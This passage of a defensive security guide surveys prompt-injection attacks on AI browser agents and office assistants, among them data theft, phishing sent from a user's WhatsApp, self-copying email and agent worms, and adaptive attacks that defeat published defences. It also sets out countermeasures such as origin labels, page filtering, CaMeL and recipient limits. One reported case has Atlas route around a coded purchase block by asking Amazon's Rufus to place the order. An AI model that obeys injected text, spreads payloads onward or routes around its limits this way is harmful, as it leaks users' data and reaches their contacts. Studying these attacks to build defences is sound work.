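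A logged-out agent can still repeat a false claim to the user or leak something the user typed in the chat, and it can't do tasks that need an account, such as filing an expense claim or replying to a client. For those tasks, Trail of Bits suggests asking users to log in again inside the agent's browser. The consulting firm could let employees use the agent logged out to compare train times, and have them log in only to the expenses site when they want to file a claim. A payload on the expenses site could then misuse that account, but not the mailbox.

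### Limiting the sites for each task

Google's Chrome keeps the user's logins but restricts where the agent can use them. According to CyberInsider's *Google launches new security architecture for AI agents in Chrome*, each task has one list of sites that the agent can only read and another of sites where it can also act. Summarising a Reddit post requires access only to Reddit, so a correct list would have blocked the Comet attack when the agent first tried to leave the site.

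But someone or something has to choose the list. Google limits the agent to origins relevant to the task, but Roesner and Kohlbrenner could not determine how Chrome selects those origins or whether malicious text could influence the selection. The limit also does little when the task requires both the mailbox and an untrusted site.

Chrome hides frames whose origins are unrelated to the task, but Iqbal points out that a third party's script can also write content directly into the main page, where the browser treats it as the site's own. On 1,270 real web pages, browsers' standard method attributed 58.7% of third-party elements to the main site in this way. An origin limit would let the agent read all of these misattributed elements.

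Trail of Bits proposes a stricter rule based on what the agent has read. If the chat contains material from one origin, the agent can send requests only to that origin. If it contains material from two or more, the agent can't send any requests. This would have stopped the Comet attack after the agent read the Reddit content, but it would also stop an employee's agent from checking a supplier's website and then updating the firm's calendar.

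Wang and colleagues' SOPGuard allows more by labeling everything the agent reads with its origin. When the agent produces a summary or a calculation, the model identifies which earlier data it used, and the result inherits those labels. Before the agent types text into a page, SOPGuard compares the text's labels with the page's origin. If any label differs, it stops and asks the user. In the Comet attack, the one-time code would carry Gmail's label, so SOPGuard would warn the user before the agent posted it on Reddit.

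In BrowserOS, SOPGuard reduced the violation rate to zero in both the attack tests and the frame test. It increased running time by 2.07 to 5.79% and changed average scores on four sets of ordinary tasks by at most 1.2 percentage points. To test the labels, the researchers had the agent combine data from 2 to 10 origins and compared its labels with those of human annotators. They divided the number of shared labels by the number of distinct labels across both sets, so a perfect match scores 1. GPT-5.4 and OpenAI's o3 scored at least 0.955 on average.

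The model that might follow the payload also chooses the text's labels, so an attacker could try to make it leave one out. Transfers that the user approves don't count as violations, so the count of zero violations doesn't measure how often people would approve a malicious transfer. Testers should also check whether the browser applies the rule when the agent opens a web address containing private data, as in ShadowLeak, and not only when it types.

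### Confirmation before consequential actions

Chaikin and Sahib recommend that an agent always ask the user immediately before a sensitive action, such as sending an email. Chrome's protections also include user confirmations, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Fortifies Chrome Agentic AI Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*. The confirmation has to appear in a part of the browser that the agent cannot operate, because a website's own consent screen no longer proves that a person agreed. In Hossen's tests, one version of the consent screen asked the reader to review the request before approving it, and the agent still clicked the button every time.

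Users may approve such requests too readily, but Chrome also has a second model that checks each proposed action against the user's goal and can veto it. This model receives only a description of the action and none of the page's content, according to Google Cloud, so a payload on the page cannot reach it directly.

Hossen moved the check to the service that receives the request. Before the agent starts, the service gets a list of what the user's task authorises, such as access for one named application to one named account. It rejects any request that does not match the list. The agent still tried to complete the action in all 70 attack runs with this check. It sent 103 requests, and the service rejected every one. All 73 runs in which the user had asked for the action succeeded.

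Naming both the account and the application was necessary. When the task named one account and the page requested access to another, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted the wrong account in all 5 runs, and the service rejected each request. GPT-5.5 detected the mismatch and did not submit the wrong account in any of 8 runs.

Few firms could adopt this check on their own. The service has to identify when an agent is operating the session and receive the user's authorisation through a channel that no web page can influence. A user who gives a vague task also has to restate it with the exact details. The check is easiest to adopt for a firm that controls both the agent and the service, as with an internal expenses system.

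An injected instruction can still cause harm after the service blocks the agent's request. In 49 of the 53 access-approval attacks that the service blocked, the agent's final answer listed approving the access review as a next step for the user. An employee who follows this advice will give the attacker the access that the service had refused. The application should report the service's decision directly instead of relying on the agent's summary.

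### Filtering by page structure

Prismata (Villa, Tan and colleagues, 2026), a system from the University of California, Berkeley, removes or disables parts of a page before the agent reads it. The same click can buy a product, reply to a stranger or open an advertisement, depending on where the button is, so Prismata uses the page's structure to determine what each button does and who wrote the text around it.

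Suppose a user asks the agent to order the best-reviewed bow tie from a shop, and one of the reviews contains a payload. Prismata processes the page in four steps:

1. **It decides which buttons, links and form fields the task needs.** For each one, a model sees only the user's task, the element and the chain of elements that contain it, up to the top of the page. The review is not part of the chain that leads to the account settings, so the payload cannot influence the decision to disable them.
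2. **It works out who wrote each part of the page.** A model reads down the tree one level at a time. When it reaches a heading such as "Reviews", it labels everything below as written by users, without reading the reviews themselves.
3. **It decides which kinds of author the task requires.** A separate model sees only the task. Here the agent needs the reviews, so they stay but become read-only. For cancelling a subscription, the system could remove them entirely.
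4. **Ordinary code enforces the result.** It removes or disables elements in the version of the page that the agent receives, and rejects any action on an element that exceeds its permissions.

Villa and colleagues tested three kinds of malicious pop-up against a browser agent using GPT-5.4-mini in WebArena, a set of realistic copies of a shop, a forum and other websites. They counted an attack as successful if the agent interacted with the planted content, such as by clicking the pop-up, even if no data left the system.

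| Pop-up | Attacks that succeeded | User's task completed during the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Offers a shortcut | 63.9% → 2.1% | 11.2% → 24.4% |
| Claims the task is finished | 92.5% → 0.0% | 2.3% → 24.8% |
| Tells the agent to ignore its instructions | 100.0% → 0.0% | 0.0% → 19.9% |
| Average | 85.5% → 0.7% | 4.5% → 23.0% |

Without any attack, Prismata lowered the share of tasks completed from 29.9% to 26.6%, a relative drop of about 11%. This agent failed most tasks even without the filter, so the drop may be different for a stronger agent on longer tasks.

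Attackers who adapted their pop-ups succeeded in 65 to 100% of attempts without Prismata and in none with it. A further test used WASP, a separate set of web attacks. For one of WASP's two goals, only 1 of 21 attempts worked without the defence, so the drop to zero is weak evidence that Prismata helps there.

The filter depends on how websites are built. Villa and colleagues examined 5,664 pages and found 90,408 places with text from users or other outsiders. Only 1,086 of these (1.2%) were in the chain above something the agent could click or fill in, and in 94 of those, no heading or other clue came first. Of the 94, 15 involved buttons or other controls, and the rest were ordinary links. These results are encouraging for an average page, but an attacker can look for the exceptions.

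Prismata handles only text, so an agent that also reads screenshots would need another filter. Prismata cannot stop a fake review from changing which bow tie the agent buys, because the user asked the agent to rely on reviews. Its checks apply to actions on page elements, such as clicks and form entries, but not to opening an address directly, so the firm would still need to limit which sites the agent can open.

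Iqbal also objects that Prismata relies on a model to infer who wrote each part of the page, and that the agent then reads everything the filter missed as one text. Iqbal's system, INTACT, records which script created each element and shows the model one element at a time. On 1,091 real pages with planted attacks, 12.8% of the attacks got past INTACT's planning step, compared with 73.1% for an ordinary agent, and those that got past INTACT could at most produce a request for the user's consent. The separation disrupted 3.7% of tasks. The evaluations of the two systems used different attacks and different measures of success, so these figures do not show which system protects better.

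### What has changed in the products

OpenAI has shut down ChatGPT Atlas, the only browser on which Roesner and Kohlbrenner demonstrated the theft. It was scheduled to stop working on 9 August 2026, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas retirement* confirms that it gets no more updates. BGR's *OpenAI Has Already Discontinued Its Controversial ChatGPT Atlas Browser* lists the replacements: a browser inside the ChatGPT desktop app, a cloud browser for agents and an extension for Chrome. According to 9to5Mac, OpenAI recommends the extension when a task needs the user's existing logins and open tabs. The Atlas results may not apply to these products, but the extension, like Atlas, gives an agent access to the user's accounts.

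The other main products were still in use in September 2026, when *BragJack Shows How Malicious Extensions Can Hijack AI Browser Agents* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported a different kind of attack on the agents in Chrome, Edge, Comet, Opera Neon and Claude in Chrome. The attack works only if the user has installed a malicious extension, and Google and Microsoft have fixed the flaws it used in Chrome and Edge. Clubic's *Des chercheurs ont réussi à détourner les fonctions IA de Chrome* mentions that the researchers also hijacked Copilot's ability to take actions in Edge. Copilot could not take actions when Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested it at the start of the year, so their favourable results for Edge are out of date.

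Because these products change quickly, the consulting firm should test the version its employees use. Roesner and Kohlbrenner have published their test pages, which the firm can host on two domains of its own. Using a test account and invented data, the firm can check whether the agent reads a frame or tab from the other domain, types what it read into a form, and remembers it in a new chat. The firm should repeat these checks after each major update and whenever it turns on a new agent feature.

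## Stopping an injected instruction from spreading to other users and agents

Most of the attacks so far harm only the person whose agent reads the payload. If the agent also passes the payload on, other people's agents may follow it and pass it on in turn, without further work by the attacker.

### Three routes and what each one needs

An agent can send the payload onward in an email, chat message or public post. The payload keeps spreading only if the recipient has an agent that reads the message, follows the payload and sends out a working copy. It stops spreading if the copy loses a part it needs to work or if something blocks the outgoing message.

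An injected instruction can also spread through a store that several users or agents share, such as the consulting firm's document index. It can spread without being copied, for as long as the entry stays in the store and people ask matching questions. It multiplies only if the affected sessions write new entries, as can happen within a single agent's memory.

Finally, a payload can spread when one agent passes its output to another, if that output still contains the payload and the second agent treats it as something to act on. This is probably why Chang and colleagues' team of GPT-4o agents ran the malicious script. The payload can't go past the last agent in a fixed sequence, but it can circulate among agents that message each other freely.

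### Morris II

In *Here Comes The AI Worm*, Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024) built an early self-copying email attack and named it Morris II, after the internet worm of 1988. They measured how often the copying worked, which Greshake and colleagues had not done in their earlier email demonstration.

The test assistant saved incoming emails in a searchable index and retrieved some of them whenever it drafted a message. The payload contained text to make the model obey, along with instructions to copy the payload into the draft and add private details from other emails. When the user sent the draft, the recipient's assistant would index it and the cycle could start again.

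The researchers gave the assistant the mailboxes of 20 Enron employees, each with 100 real emails plus the malicious one. When the assistant wrote replies or expanded drafts with 20 emails in its context, about 20% of the time it retrieved the payload, copied it into the outgoing email and leaked data.

That rate depends heavily on how small the mailboxes were. The assistant read about a fifth of each mailbox every time, so even a randomly chosen email would often have been in the context. In a mailbox with thousands of messages, the attacker would have to make the payload match likely topics much more closely.

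In a simulated chain of 20 employees, once the assistant had retrieved the payload, more than 90% of attempts copied it and leaked data up to the 11th step. By the 20th step, the rate had fallen to between 40 and 80%, depending on how many emails were in the context. These tests used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a model from 2024, so they are weak evidence of how often a current model would follow the injected instruction.

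Cohen and colleagues ran all their experiments in a laboratory, on an application they had written. They acknowledge that a person who reads the draft before sending it could see the leaked data. The attacker also cannot choose who receives the email, so the data goes to the user's correspondents instead of the attacker. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that Morris II is "zero-click" only in the sense that the recipient need not open an attachment or follow a link, and that the application still has to index, retrieve and process the email.

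The same researchers built a filter that compares each draft with the emails in the context and warns the user if the draft repeats too much of one. In the main test, it caught every copy and wrongly flagged about one in 66 legitimate drafts. It was less accurate on a different collection of emails, and the researchers did not test it against attackers who knew how it worked.

### Worms between full agents

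If an email assistant only drafts text, an injected instruction spreads only when the user sends the drafts. *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that can send messages and edit files themselves, using unmodified copies of OpenClaw on isolated networks. In the attack, an agent reads a message in a shared channel and writes the payload into its own instruction file. The agent loads this file in every later session, and it passes the payload to others in its channels.

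The attack succeeded in 63% of 2,250 trials across five models, and in 82% of those where the agent installed a malicious skill on another agent's recommendation. Some payloads passed through five agents in a row. The chains weakened mainly because models reworded the text. OpenClaw's own sandbox, which isolates the agent's actions from the rest of the computer, stopped the attack completely, but it was off in all the public configurations the researchers examined. Using different agent software for different teams may not help much, since *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) describes a worm that crosses between agent frameworks through saved files.

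*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studied how agents persuade one another to adopt and repeat a goal. In the main test of spread, two agents exchanged messages and then lost everything except their saved files. Each infected agent then met a new agent. The researchers used a language model to refine the payloads over many rounds, until some spread at a steady rate from one meeting to the next.

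An agent infected the other agent in 55% of meetings when the payload was in its instruction file, and in 17% when it had saved the payload in an ordinary file. The lower rate was mostly because the agent never mentioned the payload in its next session. This is another reason to stop agents from editing their own instruction files.

Susceptibility did not depend only on a model's ability. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune, while GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Agents often failed to pass the payload on when they had other work to do. Adding a short warning about self-spreading ideas to the instruction file stopped almost all spread, even after the researchers developed new payloads to get past it. The warning is easy to add and worth including, but prompt warnings proved unreliable in Pulipaka and colleagues' memory tests, so a firm shouldn't rely on it alone.

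### Zenity's WhatsApp demonstration

In 2026 the security company Zenity used ChatGPT Atlas, a commercial browser agent, to send phishing messages to a user's entire WhatsApp contact list (*Grand Theft Atlas*). The attacker posted a comment under a popular post on X. When the user asked Atlas to sign up for a newsletter mentioned there, the comment led the agent to a malicious site with hidden instructions. Atlas then opened WhatsApp Web, where the user was already logged in, and sent the messages from the user's account.

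The message also asked each recipient to sign up for the newsletter, according to Gulf News' *Browser AI flaws let hidden prompts blast spam*. A recipient who gave that job to a browser agent could start another round of messages. Zenity demonstrated only the first round, which shows that one misled agent can reach many people but not that the attack would keep spreading. Most WhatsApp users read their messages themselves rather than through an agent, and WhatsApp had no flaw that would carry the attack further.

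Zenity reported the attack on 11 January 2026, and OpenAI acknowledged the risk on 17 February. After Zenity presented the work in August, OpenAI said it had deployed an update earlier in the year to address the issue, and that the same protections covered browsing in the new ChatGPT app (quoted in The Indian Express' *Could hackers use AI agents to spam your WhatsApp contacts?*, 2026). Zenity maintains that there is no patch, because a browser agent is meant to act on what it reads. Both claims can be true, since an update can block the attack Zenity reported while leaving the agent open to being misled by other pages.

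### How often documented attacks persist and move

*The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) reviews 36 studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026 and records which of seven stages each attack reached. It uses "promptware" for prompts that behave like malicious software. The stages include persistence, where the payload can return after the first response, and lateral movement, where it reaches another agent, user, application or system.

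| Period | Attacks | With persistence | With lateral movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 2024 | 12 | 5 | 3 |
| 2025 to January 2026 | 21 | 12 | 8 |
| Total | 36 | 17 (47%) | 11 (31%) |

The review's text also gives six persistent attacks for 2024 in one place, but its list of incidents contains five.

Persistence and lateral movement are both broad categories. Nine of the 17 persistent attacks left the payload in something the application searches, such as a mailbox, where it might never be retrieved again. Lateral movement includes an attack in which a calendar invitation made Google Assistant operate other applications on the same device. Only four of the 11 attacks with lateral movement copied themselves to further agents or users: Morris II, ZombieAgent, Prompt Infection (a demonstration between cooperating agents) and AgentHopper (which spread through code repositories).

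Brodt and colleagues chose prominent cases, many of them demonstrations by researchers, so 31% is not the share of real attacks that spread. The rise since 2023 does show that researchers now routinely find ways for attacks to spread in products with more permissions, though it may also reflect their growing interest in looking for them.

There is much less evidence of self-spreading text in real use. Papadopoulos and colleagues examined activity on Moltbook, a social network where tens of thousands of AI agents interacted at its peak. They found several attempts but no evidence of very successful spread. When they built their own imitation of Moltbook, their usual method also failed to produce a payload that spread, partly because unrelated posts diluted it. As of August 2026, no large outbreak had been documented. The worm that Tenable analysed was malicious software rather than text that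 spread from agent to agent.

### When spread grows and when it dies out

Whether onward sending grows depends on how many new cases each case produces on average:

$$R=n\times r\times s$$

Here $n$ is the number of contacts who get the message, $r$ is the share whose agents read it, and $s$ is the share of those agents that follow the payload and send it on. Suppose an infected agent messages 50 contacts, 4% of them have agents that read the message, and the payload succeeds on 30% of those agents. Then

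$$R=50\times0.04\times0.30=0.6$$

Each round is smaller than the last, and one case leads to an average of 1 / (1 − 0.6) = 2.5 cases in total, including the first. If agents read the message for 10% of contacts, R is 50 × 0.10 × 0.30 = 1.5. The tenth round then has about 58 new cases, even though the payload is no more persuasive than before.

The calculation assumes that each case reaches new people, but contacts overlap, which slows growth. An outbreak with R above 1 can also die out by chance in its first rounds. Equivalently, Papadopoulos and colleagues state the threshold in terms of meetings: if each meeting infects the other agent with probability p, the payload tends to grow when agents meet more than 1/p others.

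The share of recipients whose assistants read a message is likely to rise as more people use agents, and it is already high inside an organisation that gives everyone the same assistant. If 60% of an employee's 50 colleagues had assistants that read the message, a payload that succeeded on only 4% of those assistants would still give R = 50 × 0.60 × 0.04 = 1.2. *Here Comes the AI Worm* (Cohen, 2025), a later version of the Morris II study, reports that each compromised client compromised 20 new ones within one to three days. That study used a network of AI email assistants, which is much more like the consulting firm than like an ordinary contact list.

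### Comparing four controls

The table applies four controls to the example with 10% readership. The effects of confirmation and labels are assumptions, chosen to show how effective each would have to be.

| Control | Calculation | New cases per case |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 × 10% × 30% | 1.5 |
| The agent can message at most 20 people | 20 × 10% × 30% | 0.6 |
| Users refuse 13.6% of bulk messages | 1.5 × 86.4% | 1.3 |
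| Users refuse half of bulk messages | 1.5 × 50% | 0.75 |
| Each user has a separate store | 50 × 10% × 30% | 1.5 |
| Labels halve the payload's success rate | 50 × 10% × 15% | 0.75 |

A limit on recipients is the most dependable of these because it needs no judgement from the model or the user. But it has to apply to the total number of people the agent messages before someone finds the infection. Under a limit of 20 people a day, a payload that survives in memory could still reach all 50 contacts by the third day, and R would return to 1.5. The firm could let the assistant reply freely to people the employee names and apply a low limit to everyone else. Employees who send newsletters would need an exception.

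Asking users to confirm bulk sending stops growth only if enough of them refuse, which in this example means at least a third. The 13.6% in the table, the share of developers who refused a dangerous command in Anthropic's study, would not be enough. People may be more likely to refuse a message to their entire contact list, particularly if the application displays the text and the number of recipients, but the study didn't measure that. The application must enforce the confirmation itself. Atlas messaged every contact even though it had been instructed to ask before sending messages.

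Separate stores keep a planted entry from reaching other users through a shared store, but they leave R unchanged because they do nothing about outgoing messages. Suppose 200 employees share an index, 30% ask a question that retrieves the planted entry, and the entry misleads the assistant in 30% of those cases. It then affects 200 × 0.30 × 0.30 = 18 people, whereas in a separate store it could affect only one. Separation also prevents the privacy failure that Lin and colleagues describe, in which a search across pooled memories returns another user's entries. It has to cover shared files too, because some agents in their survey passed goals on through files when they had no memory tool.

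The drawback is that one employee's assistant can't learn from another's work. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026) presents a compromise that shares reusable experience between users but keeps personal preferences separate. It still calls for consent and safeguards in real deployments, since a planted "successful procedure" is the kind of entry such a system would share. The firm could require the same human approval for these entries as for its document index.

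If text passed between agents keeps its source label, the receiving agent's software can refuse to run a script or send a bulk message based on outside text. Telling the model about the source may also help a little. In Papadopoulos and colleagues' tests, agents were much harder to infect when the conversation appeared to be on a social network. But these studies didn't measure how far enforced labels reduce spread, and a label inside the firm's system normally disappears when the text leaves as an ordinary email, so the recipient's system has to attach its own.

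Labels should accompany requests as well as documents. In a second Zenity attack, a fixed limit in Atlas's code prevented it from pressing Amazon's final purchase button, so Atlas asked Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, to place the order, and Rufus placed it. Nobody had injected anything into Rufus, but it could not tell that the request came from a misled agent and not from the customer.

Combining controls can bring R below 1 even when no single control does. Alone, a limit of 40 recipients would reduce R to 1.2, refusals by 13.6% of users would reduce it to 1.3, and labels that cut the payload's success rate from 30% to 20% would reduce it to 1.0. With all three, R is 40 × 0.10 × 0.20 × 0.864 ≈ 0.7. This assumes that the controls fail independently, which may be too optimistic if a message that looks legitimate to the agent also looks legitimate to its user.

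## Choosing system-wide safeguards and testing whether they hold

Most of the controls described so far protect a single component or route. A firm choosing safeguards for a whole assistant can sort them into two families. Resistance measures, which include training, marking untrusted text and classifiers, lower the chance that the model obeys an injected instruction. Containment measures limit what the assistant can do if the model obeys anyway. They include fixed plans, separating the model that plans from the one that reads, information-flow labels, least privilege and confirmation.

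### Resistance and containment

In training, the developer gives the model many tasks in which outside text contains an injected instruction, and rewards it for continuing the user's task. Marking puts special tokens around part of the prompt to show the model which text to trust, and a related method repeats the user's request after the outside text. A classifier is a separate, usually small model that reads a passage and flags it if it looks like an injection.

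These measures are easy to add because they don't limit what the assistant can do. An employee notices them only when a classifier blocks something legitimate. But a payload that gets through can use all of the assistant's abilities.

Containment measures take some of those abilities away. Kim and colleagues describe seven design dimensions on which an agent's flexibility trades off against its security, including its workflow. In a rigid workflow, the developer writes the sequence of steps. In the most flexible, the model chooses each step as it goes, so a payload it reads at step two can redirect every later step. Fixing the plan before the model reads any outside text prevents this. Least privilege gives each part of the system only the permissions its job requires, such as a read-only credential for a mailbox. Meta's Rule of Two, Prismata's disabled buttons and MemLineage's gate on addresses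 that come from memory are also containment measures.

Asking the user to confirm an action counts as containment only if the application enforces it. OpenAI gives its agents a written policy on when to ask, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests of the policy on simulated office tasks with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. The policy cut the share of runs with an unintended outcome from 18.8% to 8.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only from 3.4% to 3.0% for the newer GPT-6 Astra. The policy works only if the model follows it, so a payload that misleads the model can also lead it to act without asking.

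### One request handled by CaMeL

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) presents CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), which combines several containment measures. CaMeL builds on Willison's 2023 dual-LLM pattern, in which one model plans and acts while another reads untrusted content. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), which describes a successor, this separation protects the plan, but a payload may still change the data in a correctly chosen tool call. CaMeL therefore attaches labels called capabilities to every value, recording where it came from and who may read it.

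Suppose an employee asks the office assistant to email the draft budget to the client contact named in Tuesday's meeting notes. Clients can edit the notes, and an attacker has planted two things in them: an instruction to forward the employee's mailbox, and a false email address for the contact. An assistant built like CaMeL would handle the request as follows:

1. The planning model receives the employee's request and the list of tools, but not the notes. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program opens the notes, extracts the contact's address, opens the budget and emails the budget to that address.
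2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, starts running the program. It opens the notes and labels their text as coming from a document that clients can edit.
3. The interpreter passes the notes to a second, quarantined model and asks it for an email address. This model has no tools. It may obey the planted instruction, but it cannot forward a mailbox, and the program has no step that would. At worst, it returns the wrong address.
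4. The interpreter stores the address as a variable, labelled as coming from the notes. The planning model doesn't read it.
5. The interpreter opens the budget and labels it with the people who may read it, in this case the project team and the real client contact.
6. Before sending the email, the interpreter applies the firm's policy that a document may go only to its permitted readers. The false address isn't on the list, so the interpreter blocks the email or asks the employee.

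Separation defeated the forwarding instruction, and the labels caught the false address. Neither depended on a model recognising an attack.

### What CaMeL costs and what it can't stop

Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated tasks for agents with tools. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its security guarantees in force, while an undefended system completed 84%. This seven-point loss is modest, but it depends on the mix of tasks. If an employee asks the assistant to follow the steps in a supplier's setup guide, the planning model can't write the program in advance, however capable it is, because the steps are in the guide.

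Someone also has to write the policies. If the firm forgets to list the real client contact as a reader of the budget, the interpreter will block a legitimate email.

CaMeL does not protect against false content in a document. An attacker who changes a figure in the meeting notes can still make a summary of them wrong. A wrong value can also pass a policy. For example, the policy above checks who receives the budget but not whether it is the right version.

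The design also depends on the planning model reading only trustworthy text. Many assistants load long-term memory, tool descriptions and instruction files at the start of a session. If that text reaches the planning model, a payload in any of it is treated as trusted and can shape the program the model writes. The same happens if an employee pastes a stranger's text into a request. A firm that adopts CaMeL therefore still needs the controls on memory, tools and files.

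A program can also reveal information through which actions it takes. If it opens a supplier's web page only when the budget exceeds a limit, the supplier can infer something about the budget from the visit, even though the request contains no private data. The interpreter has to track such conditions as well as the values the program sends.

### Successors from 2026

*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) supplies a mathematical basis for this kind of guarantee, a property called noninterference. In its simplest form:

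$$x\sim_T x'\;\Rightarrow\;P(x)\sim_T P(x')$$

Here $P$ is the program, $x$ and $x'$ are two inputs, and $\sim_T$ means that two inputs or two outputs agree in everything labelled trusted. If two inputs differ only in their untrusted parts, every trusted output must be the same. An attacker can therefore rewrite the untrusted document in any way without changing those outputs.

The paper proves such a theorem for a small programming language that includes calls to a language model, and then expresses CaMeL in that language. In its worked example, the injected prompt could not change the subject or body of an email, and the program sent the correct message. The theorem covers every possible payload, which testing cannot do. But it assumes the labels are correct, so it does not protect against an attack if the software labels a stranger's document as trusted.

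*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends CaMeL to systems with several agents. In one of its examples, an attacker plants a payload in a database. A database agent reads it and passes the results to an orchestrator, the agent that assigns work to the others. Both agents receive the payload as tool output, so CaMeL treats it as untrusted data in each. Requests from the orchestrator to other agents need more care, because an agent's planner normally treats the request it receives as trusted. The orchestrator may have copied outside text into that request, so the text has to keep its untrusted label when it is passed on.

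*CaMeLoT* adds temporal logic, a formal language for rules about the order of events. A firm could require, for example, that an approval precede every payment. Software can check the planning model's program against the rule before running any of it. The logic can also express liveness rules, which require something to eventually happen. These are useful because a safeguard that blocks every action would satisfy most security rules but leave the employee's work undone.

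### Defences that failed once attackers adapted

Developers often test resistance measures on a fixed collection of known attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences with attacks designed to beat each one. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

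The researchers' automated attacks repeatedly proposed a payload, tried it on the defended system, scored the result and used the score to improve the next payload. One version used a language model to vary the most successful payloads, and another trained the attacking model through reinforcement learning, rewarding it for successful attacks. The researchers also held an online competition with more than 500 participants.

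Of the 12 defences, ten targeted prompt injection and two addressed only users who try to get forbidden content from a model. The table covers eight of the ten prompt injection defences.

| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks text in the prompt | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after outside text | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on attacks | 96% |
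| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Classify text as safe or unsafe | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Classifies text as safe or unsafe | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and compares its tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

On the fixed attacks in AgentDojo, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching had kept attack success as low as 1%, and MetaSecAlign had kept it to 2%. Those results alone would have made all three look nearly secure. StruQ, another training method, and Data Sentinel, which checks whether a passage distracts a model from repeating a secret key, are not in the table. Both were bypassed in every case tested.

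Human attackers were the most successful. On a selected set of scenarios and defences, they collectively succeeded in every case, while the automated search succeeded in 69%. A team that tests only with automated attacks could miss nearly a third of the weaknesses people would find.

Nasr and colleagues measured whether someone could break each defence, so these rates do not predict how many malicious emails would get past it in daily use or how much effort a typical criminal would spend. The attackers had ample computing power, and the search against the classifiers received each classifier's confidence score after every attempt. A stranger emailing the consulting firm would get no such feedback. Nasr and colleagues chose these conditions because security engineers usually assume that an attacker knows the design and has the resources to attack it. They also tested each defence on its own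 benchmark, so the table does not rank the defences.

All 12 were resistance measures, so their failures aren't evidence against CaMeL or other containment designs. Nasr and colleagues still recommend classifiers as a low-overhead way to stop unsophisticated attacks, but the firm shouldn't let a classifier be the only safeguard between a stranger's email and the client files.

Zhan, Fang and colleagues found the same pattern in defences built specifically for agents. In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, they bypassed all eight defences they tested, with attack success rates consistently above 50%.

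### Reading an attack rate

A published attack rate is hard to interpret without knowing the number of attempts, whether the attacks were fixed or adaptive, what the model was doing, and which safeguards were on. Anthropic's February 2026 results for Claude Opus 4.6 varied widely with the task, the number of attempts and the safeguards. According to the technology news site VentureBeat, no attack succeeded in 200 attempts when the model worked in a restricted coding environment. When it operated a computer through the screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Within 200 attempts, the success rate was 78.6% without extra safeguards and 57.1% with them.

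Failure rates can also depend on how an attack reaches the model. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes low failure rates when attacks came directly through the chat and higher ones when they came through tools and outside content. Tests using tools and outside content are the relevant ones for the office assistant.

Repeated attempts can turn a small chance into a large one. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

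$$1-(1-p)^k$$

If each injection attempt has a 1% chance of succeeding, 100 independent attempts have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). An attacker who can send emails for almost nothing may well make that many.

However, real attempts are not independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks on that model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% within 10 and 63% within 100. If attempts were independent, the last two rates would have been 38% and 99%.

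The most likely explanation is that some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. Suppose each attempt has a 2% chance of success in half of the scenarios, and attacks never succeed in the other half. The average chance per attempt is still 1%, but after 100 attempts the attacker has succeeded in only 0.5 × (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) ≈ 43% of scenarios, because repeated attempts do nothing in the other half. If each scenario's chance stays fixed across attempts, the formula always overestimates the attacker's success when scenarios vary in this way.

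A test that repeats the same payload 100 times would understate the risk from attackers who learn from failure. Radware's first ShadowLeak emails failed, but after several revisions the attack worked every time.

Attempts against different employees at the same firm are also correlated. Suppose a stranger sends one payload to 200 employees, and each employee's assistant has a 0.2% chance of following it. If the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.998²⁰⁰ ≈ 33%. But the assistants all use the same model and safeguards, so a payload will probably have the same result on most of them. This makes a breach less likely than 33%, but worse if it happens.

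### The newest comparable rates

The best basis for comparing developers is a set of attacks collected by Gray Swan, a security company that runs public competitions. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe a competition in which 464 participants made 272,000 attempts on 13 models. The success rate ranged from 0.5% to 8.5% across models. The paper's co-authors included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the US and UK governments' AI institutes.

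Developers now report how often Gray Swan's attacks succeed at least once in 15 attempts. Schneier (2026) reproduces Anthropic's July results in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, and OpenAI published its own results in September. In December, Gray Swan launched a public tracker of its results. The newest figures come from coverage of the tracker in iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*.

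| Model | Success within 15 attempts | Published by |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | Anthropic, July 2026 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 2.3% | Gray Swan, December 2026 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.5% | Gray Swan, December 2026 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% | Anthropic, July 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% | OpenAI, September 2026 |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% | Anthropic, July 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | Anthropic, July 2026 |
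| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% | OpenAI, September 2026 |
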